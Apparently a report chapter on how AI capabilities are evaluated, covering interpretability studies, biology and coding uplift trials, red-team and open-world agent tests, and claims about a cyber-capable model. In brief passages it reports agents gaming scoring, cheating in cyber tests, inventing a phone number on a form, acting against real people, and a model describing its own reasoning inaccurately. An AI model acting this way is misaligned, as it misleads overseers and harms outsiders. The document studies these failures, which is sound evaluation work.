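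The evidence doesn't yet show whether the gap between coding skill and judgment is a lag or is lasting. Either way, a high coding score is poor evidence that a system in use today has good judgment. But if the gap is a lag, a developer could reasonably expect a model two years from now to have the judgment that people might infer from today's coding scores, while that forecast would be too optimistic if the gap is lasting.

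The materials project contains both sorts of work. A program can quickly check the simulation code, and the developer's software tests are fair evidence about that part. A second laboratory can check the final material, but only after three months. Nobody can grade the decision in week five to drop one family of compounds and start on another, and the agents in the shadow evaluations tended to stick with their current approach at that point.

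## Evidence from inside the model

When nobody can grade a model's decision, an evaluator can still try to find out how the model reached it. Suppose we open a calculator and find that it adds column by column, carries digits, and has room for eight digits. We can then predict that it will add any two seven-digit numbers correctly and fail when the answer needs nine digits, even though we have tried almost none of those sums. We could not infer this from a thousand correct answers alone. Toxicologists reasoned similarly when they compared metabolisms and chose the rat over the mouse as a guide to humans.

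Interpretability researchers try to do the same for neural networks. They can read a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and change them to see how the output changes. Working out what the numbers mean is harder.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Shortcut learning happens when a network relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but has nothing to do with the task. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated these results by training networks in the same way, with 112,120 negative images from one American hospital and 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers. Any visible difference between the two sources would therefore distinguish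 the positive images from the negative ones.

The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem. DeGrave and colleagues then made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps often highlighted the small markers that label the patient's left or right side. To check that the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the odds for the positive image fell by a factor of about 280. Almost none of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

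The swap shows that accuracy on new images does not establish accuracy at a new hospital. It needs only the original images, so the developers could have tried it before any other hospital took part. Testing at another hospital would not always reveal a shortcut, because some shortcuts work in both places. The researchers found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both the original and the new hospital, a network that relied on sex would pass the outside test and then fail wherever the proportions differed.

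*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable models. Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in a popular open collection of images, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Finding no shortcut in a collection rules out only the cues that the researchers checked.

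### How language models add

Addition is a useful subject for this research because everyone knows what a correct method looks like. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) explained the whole algorithm of a tiny network that only did addition, and identified a rare kind of sum on which its error was high. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, copied the parts of an accurate six-digit addition network into a new one, which learned to use them for subtraction as well. With an explanation this complete, an evaluator can make claims about sums that nobody has tried, as with the calculator.

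General language models use messier methods. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four of these models, mainly Llama 3 8B. By changing one component's activations at a time, they found a circuit, a small set of components that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on simple arithmetic. Within the circuit, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce the right answers, and 91% of these neurons followed a recognisable rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others may respond because 226 is even. Each rule makes certain answers a little more likely, and together they favour 158. The researchers call this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics".

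The rules do affect the answers. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%. But knowing the rules helped little in predicting which problems the model would get wrong. On average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, which counts against the hypothesis that it failed where too few rules applied. The rules pushed only slightly less strongly towards the right answer on the problems it got wrong.

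This finding undermines the inference that a model can add in general because it adds small numbers correctly. All the numbers in the study were below about 1,000, and a rule for answers between 150 and 180 does not help with a seven-digit sum. Llama also processes each of these small numbers as a single unit, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model that processes one digit at a time might work differently.

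Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, computes 36 + 59. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the model uses parallel paths. One estimates that the answer is near 92, while another works out that the last digit is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as taught in school. An evaluator therefore can't learn a model's method just by asking.

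The same study also shows that the model's skill at addition carries over to at least some tasks that don't look like sums. The component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in a table of astronomical measurements and in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model wrote 1998.

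Other researchers describe the mechanism differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models place numbers along a helix and add by rotating it, much as a clock's hand turns. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a module that places numbers on several circles and finds the sum's remainder on each. For 6 + 8, it gets 0 on the circle for 2, 4 on the circle for 5 and 4 on the circle for 10.

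These accounts may describe the same computation at different levels, but they suggest different limits. A bag of rules should fail wherever the rules are weak. A module with only circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 could not tell 14 from 114. To predict failures, an evaluator has to know which account applies to the model and how large the numbers can get before it stops applying.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

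Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to problems that Kepler's geometry could not solve. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million sequences of simulated planetary positions. Its predictions for solar systems outside its training data were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation it accounts for) above 0.9999.

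They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet, which under Newton's law depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The network's force predictions were poor. A program that searches for equations found a different law behind the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples, so the examples contained enough information to identify the law.

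The result supports expecting the network to be accurate on new orbits of the kind it trained on, but not on other questions about the same physics. Vafa and colleagues taught the network new tasks from small sets of examples and studied its predictions for the remaining cases. They chose this method over reading activations, which they considered hard to interpret and possibly a poor guide to behaviour on new data. An evaluator can use their method on any model they can fine-tune.

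They found a similar gap in Othello, a board game. Their networks nearly always proposed legal moves, but tended to treat different boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both. Networks that tracked the board better were also better at learning something new about it, such as which player had more pieces. The correlation ranged from about 0.46 to 0.97, depending on the question.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could see. Its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly when it saw 100 positions, and the force almost perfectly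 when it saw only two.

The network that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately than the one with the force law, so a developer choosing by score would pick the first. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network with the force law would cope better with situations unlike its training, but they did not test this.

It is unclear how far these results apply to large language models, whose training data includes Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues gave three of these models, including OpenAI's o3, a few known forces and asked for the rest, and most of the answers were poor. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and all three models are now outdated.

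### Predicting errors from activations

If a mechanism explains a model's correct answers, an evaluator might predict errors by checking whether the model still uses it. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama 3 8B on five tasks in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. The researchers knew which activations carry the key comparison, so they copied those activations from a new question into runs on old questions that the model had answered correctly. If the model used the same mechanism on the new question, its answers to the old questions should change in the way that mechanism predicts.

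They compared this check with the model's confidence and with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict success from activations without information about what those activations do. The table gives the AUROC for questions in the familiar form and the same questions in a different currency format, such as a lira sign instead of a dollar sign.

| Basis of the prediction | Familiar format | Changed format |
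|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| A probe at the end of the question | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| The check on the known mechanism | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The probe was best on familiar questions but lost most of its advantage over chance when the currency changed, much as the X-ray networks did at new hospitals. The mechanism check held up far better, giving the best predictions in 8 of 10 such changes across the five tasks. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, researchers know only part of the mechanism, and Huang and colleagues found that the check had no clear advantage over the model's confidence. Their method also requires running the model on the new question, so the evaluator still has to pose the task, though they don't need to know the right answer.

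Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, avoided that requirement. They trained hundreds of small networks on tasks that several rules could solve equally well. They then predicted which rule each network would follow on unfamiliar inputs, using only its internal patterns on familiar ones. Some of these patterns worked against the rule they predicted, so an internal sign can be a good predictor without causing the behavior. However, an evaluator who relies on such a sign needs evidence that it has worked for similar models.

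Most of the 2026 work uses probes. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicts success before the model writes anything. Prediction is harder when the model reasons at length. For one model at high reasoning effort, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a more flexible one 0.76. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) applies probes to agents, aiming to stop runs that are going to fail. In a crafting game, a probe after the first round predicted eventual failure with an AUROC of 0.81 for one small model and 0.86 for another. In a shopping task, the AUROC for one model rose from 0.59 to 0.90 by the third round. Such a warning would be valuable to a laboratory in the first week of a three-month project, but a probe must be trained on runs with known outcomes, and nobody has a collection of finished three-month runs.

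Probes may also add little to what an evaluator can see from outside the model. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compared them with ten visible features of a written answer, such as its length and format. When the answers were marked carefully, the visible features predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the probe. Even before the model had answered, four features of the question's difficulty predicted correctness better than every probe when the questions changed. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that output confidence did as well as probes or better in all but the smallest models. Probes are therefore useful mainly when someone needs a warning before any answer appears. An evaluator should try demand ratings and other simple predictors first, and credit the probe only with the accuracy it adds to theirs.

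In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) describe a current competition with a harder task. Entrants receive an olympiad problem that a model has solved and predict whether the model will still succeed when the problem changes, for example when a triangle has different side lengths. Guessing would be right half the time. In the organisers' trials, a probe was right 58% of the time and a method that used the model's confidence signals was right 69% of the time, with margins of error of roughly 8 and 10 points. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) suggests measuring the smallest internal disturbance that would change the answer. This could identify fragile answers, although a wrong answer may also be hard to disturb.

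### When another mechanism takes over

A correct explanation of one answer may not apply to another. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model internally identified Texas and then Austin, and when the researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" inside the model, it answered Sacramento. They also found a shortcut that led directly from Dallas to Austin. Both routes give the right answer for Dallas, but for a town that rarely appears in the training data, the shortcut might be missing or lead to the wrong city. The trace for Dallas doesn't show which route would determine the answer for that town.

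Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered a small fraction of what the model was doing. These gaps matter most for claims that a model cannot do something. If researchers look for a dangerous ability inside a model and find nothing, the most likely reason may be that their tools missed it. Lindsey and colleagues write that such a search, as part of a safety argument, would justify only a very modest change of opinion.

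Nobody could trace three months of decisions in the materials project, since understanding a single step can take a researcher an hour or two, but the developer could examine a few important choices. Suppose the model prefers one family of compounds. Evaluators could change the measurements while keeping the names, then give the original measurements to a less well-known compound. If they have access to the activations, they could also check whether the name or the measurements drive the choice. If the choice depends on how well known the compound is, the model's good record on well-studied materials is no reason to trust it with a new one.

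## Trials that measure what people achieve with the system

Tests of a system working alone leave out the person who uses it, and many capability claims include that person. A biosecurity official may want to know whether a chatbot would let a beginner do laboratory work that normally takes years of training. A research manager may want to know whether chemists would finish projects sooner with an assistant. Both are asking about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the AI system than without it:

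uplift = P(success with the system) − P(success without it)

A benchmark score doesn't measure what people achieve with the system or what they would achieve without it. A model may answer a hard question correctly and still provide no uplift, because a search engine would have found the same answer or because knowing the answer wasn't the difficult part of the task. The score can also understate uplift, since a user can ask follow-up questions and check one model's answer against another's.

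Researchers estimate both terms with a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who works with the system and who works without it. If people chose their own group, the group with AI might do better only because keener people had joined it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be luck must come from access to the system.

The result also depends on what the comparison group can use, which in most trials is the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared novices using Reflection's model Beam with novices using another model, Kimi K3, because Reflection wanted to know how much releasing Beam would add to existing risks. If such a trial finds no uplift, the new model may still be very helpful, but no more so than the existing one.

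### Biology at a computer

Some of the most careful trials are in biology. Researchers are not allowed to test directly whether a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, so they use proxy tasks that range from answering written questions to producing a harmless virus.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) reports a study done entirely on computers. Fifty-seven novices worked on eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of them, from fields such as philosophy, alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had a technical background and could program, and most did one long task, either with models or with only the internet. People with models could use several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

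Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the others, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The figure is an odds ratio. If p₁ is the success rate with models and p₀ the rate without, then

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Accuracy itself rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to over 17%, but novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong. On a test of practical virology problems, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without models and 22.2% for experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have done better with more time.

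On one of the eight sets, a long virology exercise, the models gave no advantage. Novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, which may have left the models with little to add, and the researchers also accidentally omitted part of the instructions.

Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with models averaged 25.3%. Uplift is therefore a poor substitute for testing the system alone. Even if chemists did no better with the materials model than without it, the model might still be able to run a project by itself.

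### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Physical trials are rarer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2025, with eight and ten participants. The larger one, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), recruited employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The results favored the group with AI, but five people per group were too few to show much.

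*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a far bigger trial, also in February. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All first received four hours of training in using language models. Then 77 were randomly assigned to use the leading models of the time as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so refusals were less likely to hide an effect.

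Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. The researchers decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together these tasks model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although participants did them as separate exercises. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used models.

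Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about 76% of the time.

Most of the smaller outcomes, by contrast, favored the group with models. In that group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without models (P = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps. The group with models had a higher success rate at every step except final completion of the DNA task.

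After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in the trial (the core three, a pipetting exercise and a measurement task) in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This estimate uses more of the data than the main outcome does, but the researchers did not plan it in advance, and it generalizes to a typical task from only five.

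### Why nine completions settle so little

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, or about 14 and 31 completions. In the trial, five people finished without models and four finished with them. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. If three more people with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.38, close to the pooled estimate. Even if models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few completions would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

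A gain in the early steps can easily go undetected in a count of completions. If models raise the share of people who pass the first stage from 50% to 80%, and one in ten of those people then passes the last stage with or without a model, the completion rate rises from 5% to 8%. In a trial with 75 people in each group, that is about four completions against six, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

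The trial did rule out a very large effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the result. The median forecasts were that 12% of participants would finish without models and 27% with them. If the true rate with models were 27%, about 21 of the 77 people who had them would have finished, and a result as low as the actual four would be extremely unlikely. Active Site, which ran the trial, wrote in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is a fair reading, but the evidence does not establish that models give novices no help in the laboratory.

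### From written answers to physical work

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and infers that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers a task between the two, planning a virology experiment. Non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with those without.

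The table puts all the results on the same scale. The last two odds ratios and their approximate intervals follow from the success rates in the laboratory trial.

| What people had to do | With models | Without | Odds ratio (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions and write code | Over 17% | About 5% | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Write a feasible plan | Not given | Not given | 4.7 (2.8 to 7.9) |
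| Grow cells in a laboratory | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.8 (0.9 to 3.5) |
| Complete all three laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 (0.2 to 3.0) |

The intervals for the written work overlap slightly with those for the laboratory, so chance may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The outcomes also differ, because Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each answer and Hong and colleagues counted only people who had finished three long tasks.

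This difference also seems to matter when all of the work is digital, since a cybersecurity trial produced a pattern similar to the laboratory result. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people simulated attacks to carry out, half of them with AI. Novices gained most on the first questions in each attack. On the easiest complete attack, AI raised their completion rate by 18 percentage points, but most of the gains for complete attacks were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder ones with or without AI. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, which also slowed people down.

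The most natural explanation for the gap in biology is hands-on skill, which text can't easily teach, but the laboratory trial only partly supports it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the explanation. But models seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on sterile technique and a trained eye. They helped least in completing the DNA task, which begins with planning that people can do at a computer.

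*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and conversations to find out what went wrong in that task. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the original analysis had counted 56 as requesting the right ones. But many had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong materials and four more used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The models had often given incorrect advice on this step.

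If the 31 people with unworkable plans had received workable ones and then succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who already had them, completions of the DNA task would have risen from 12 to about 25. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who found a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Even with a workable plan, 17 people failed, so hands-on skill was still an obstacle, but a smaller one than the original count implied.

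Some participants may also have used the models poorly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could interpret images. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells, but UK AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model succeeded more often. Neither comparison was randomized, because people choose how much to use a model, and both struggling and determined participants may ask more questions. Researchers could separate planning from hands-on skill by giving every participant a correct written plan and testing whether models still helped.

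### Developers who believed they were faster

In software, researchers can run a trial on the target task itself. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers for METR's first such trial. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from large projects on which they had worked for five years on average. Chance decided, task by task, whether they could use AI. The researchers measured

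S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. Economists predicted −39% and machine-learning experts −38%. The developers themselves expected −24%, and after the trial they believed that AI had saved them 20%. The measured result was +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%, so the tasks had taken longer with AI.

The developers were fairly good at estimating time in general, and their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. They were wrong only about the effect of AI, even after using it for the whole trial. An evaluator should therefore put little weight on users' reports of how much a system speeds up their work.

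Becker and colleagues think the slowdown came partly from the setting. The developers knew their code extremely well, the projects averaged over a million lines, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

### When nobody wants to be in the control group

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the ten returning developers 18% less time with AI (the interval for the change in time was −38% to +9%) and the 47 new developers 4% less time (−15% to +9%). METR believes the true time savings were larger, because the people and tasks with the most to gain had dropped out.

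Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged others. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A trial will underestimate the average time AI saves if developers withhold tasks on which it helps. Say that AI saves no time on half of a developer's tasks and halves the time on the rest, and that all the tasks would take equally long without it. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds from the trial half of the tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving will be about 17%.

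Measuring time also became harder because developers would start an AI agent on one task and work on another while they waited. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially, but calls the method "now unreliable". A speedup is plausible given how many developers refused to work without AI, but its size is unknown.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. METR could assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but even more developers might then refuse to take part. It could set the tasks itself, but they would be somewhat less realistic. Surveys are cheap, and METR (2026) considers them a useful complement to other evidence, but it warns that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. Such answers were far off in the first trial.

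### How quickly the results age

The first developer trial used tools from February to June 2025. In a LessWrong post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant found it believable that AI was a hindrance in February but much less believable that it was still one a few months later, because the models had improved so much.

The laboratory trial faced the same difficulty. Four new leading models came out while it was running, according to one of its senior authors in a post for METR (2026). The trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and it cost $1.9 million. The author proposes a trial about every six months, mainly to check whether the faster benchmark tests still predict what people can do, and advises developers to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

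The estimate of 1.42 and its upper limit of 2.62 therefore describe people using models from mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with badly written questions. Better advice should help, but we can't tell from old conversations whether a novice would follow it. After learning the result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected little change. Their median forecast for the group with models was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because they were made before the reanalysis traced many of the failures to bad advice.

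The result for people without models should stay useful longer, because it doesn't depend on which model is current. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how many novices could do this work with only the internet, and now they can start from a figure of 6.6%. The materials developer could likewise record how chemists do on their own, then compare that with how chemists do using later models. This record would be a rough baseline and wouldn't replace a new control group, since the next chemists might be better or worse than the first.

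## Red-team exercises and attempts at the real task

The laboratory trial measured what novices achieved on average, which is poor evidence about what one skilled and patient user could do. A developer deciding whether to release a model may worry more about that user. A red-team exercise is an organised search for what people can get a system to do. The team rewrites its prompts, builds new scaffolds, fine-tunes the model if it has access, and tries again after each failure. The team can attempt the target task itself if the task is safe. Otherwise it has to use proxy tasks, and its most important finding may be that the system failed those tasks.

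### What a success establishes

Suppose a team of chemists and engineers runs the materials model on 20 three-month projects at once, and one produces a new solid that a second laboratory confirms. This shows that the model can complete such a project with that scaffold and with those experts preparing the runs. A laboratory without its own engineers might not get even one success.

Red teams tend to announce their successes, so readers need to know how many attempts there were. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

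1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. Someone who hears only about the success can't tell whether the chance of success per attempt is 5% or 95%.

The result also depends on the opposition. Synthesizing a compound doesn't involve overcoming an opponent, but the owner of a computer network may notice an intruder and shut them out. A simulated attack on an unmonitored network leaves out that response.

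### Long tasks in real settings

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) describes a kind of test that comes close to attempting the target task. An open-world evaluation gives an agent one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks, usually in a real setting with live users or services. People may help when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a check that the user is human. The researchers then read the agent's logs closely instead of relying on an average score.

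In their own first case, the researchers asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, nearly all of it for checking whether Apple had replied. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent could not find login details it had already been given.

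The logs and the app show that the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form, that the app's sound switch did nothing, and that the screenshot in the store had obvious formatting errors. The run shows that an agent can get a simple app published with very little help, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent can make a good one.

Kapoor and colleagues also survey ten earlier cases, including these:

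| Task | What the agents achieved | What limits the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Write a C compiler, for about $20,000 | It compiled the Linux kernel and passed 99% of a demanding test suite | Less efficient than a standard compiler with optimisation off; beyond about 100,000 lines, repairs broke working parts |
| Write a web browser, using hundreds of agents | It displayed simple websites | Far from production quality |
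| Rebuild a web framework, for about $1,100 | It covered 94% of the original's functions | The original came with tests, and existing software did much of the work |
| Run a small shop | A weekly profit in the second phase | People talked the agent into giving away stock |
| Play *Pokémon Red* | Progress in the story | Stuck in one place for about 80 hours |
| Train a network to work as a computer | Success with human guidance | Without guidance, both agents gamed the scoring |

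Although each case is a sample of one, Kapoor and colleagues argue that a single success may be enough to show what an agent can do under favourable conditions, and that large samples are needed only to estimate average performance. They call this best case an "upper bound", whereas Barnett and Thiergart would call it a lower bound, because the agent might do still better with more money or a better scaffold.

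The reply works for successes but doesn't help much with failures. An agent that succeeds one time in twenty will fail a single run 95% of the time, so finding a rare best case can take as many runs as estimating an average. Kapoor and colleagues accept that one success is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go, and recommend reporting success rates for a given budget where possible.

Human help is harder to deal with. Restarting a crashed program doesn't change the claim about the agent, but suggesting a method does. The successful run in the last case in the table supports a claim about an agent with a guide. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask researchers to record when, why and how anyone stepped in, and to publish the logs. The logs matter even when nobody helps, since The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all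 five models used methods that weren't allowed in some cybersecurity tests.

Realistic conditions can also put outsiders at risk. The UK government's AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests in 2026 after agents acted against real people (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### The claims about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. The main claim, as summarised in CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, was that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's early evidence consisted of individual finds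 because no public benchmark was hard enough for the model.

Such finds show that a model can do something, but they are hard to compare across models. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that finds in real software depend on which system the testers choose and on their tools, skill and luck, and that nobody can reuse a flaw as a clean test once it is public. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack, since the faulty code may not be running or may not lead to anything useful to an attacker.

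Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. To measure exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from about the same time, was three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. Newer and harder benchmarks separated the two models more clearly than older ones, on which both were near the maximum. Cheng and colleagues report that, on one of the newer tests, Mythos Preview reached the highest level of control in 21 of 41 cases, and no other model reached it in the same set-up.

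*The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, disputes that there was a sudden jump and describes the latest models as in line with long-term trends. But its example is a roughly accurate forecast of scores on a software engineering benchmark. Progress could have been steady in ordinary programming but sudden in exploiting flaws, so Epoch AI's index is the better evidence on that skill.

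The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws recorded among 21 notable organisations rose above their 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. However, Project Glasswing also included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The May figure is 3.6 times the 2025 level, so if the organisations had also spent 3.6 times as much on looking for flaws, the figures would be consistent with no improvement per dollar.

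Epoch AI looked for cases where earlier tools had already searched thoroughly. The developers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, by contrast, rated the model on par with elite security researchers. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws are serious. That could save people a lot of checking, but it is a weaker claim than saying the model finds far more flaws.

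Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports the experience of early users, most of whom had the skills to direct the model and check its results. An attacker without those skills might get much less from it. Within weeks, security specialists were reacting more calmly than governments had, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

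### From a weak network to a stronger one

The AI Security Institute independently tested the model on whole attacks. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

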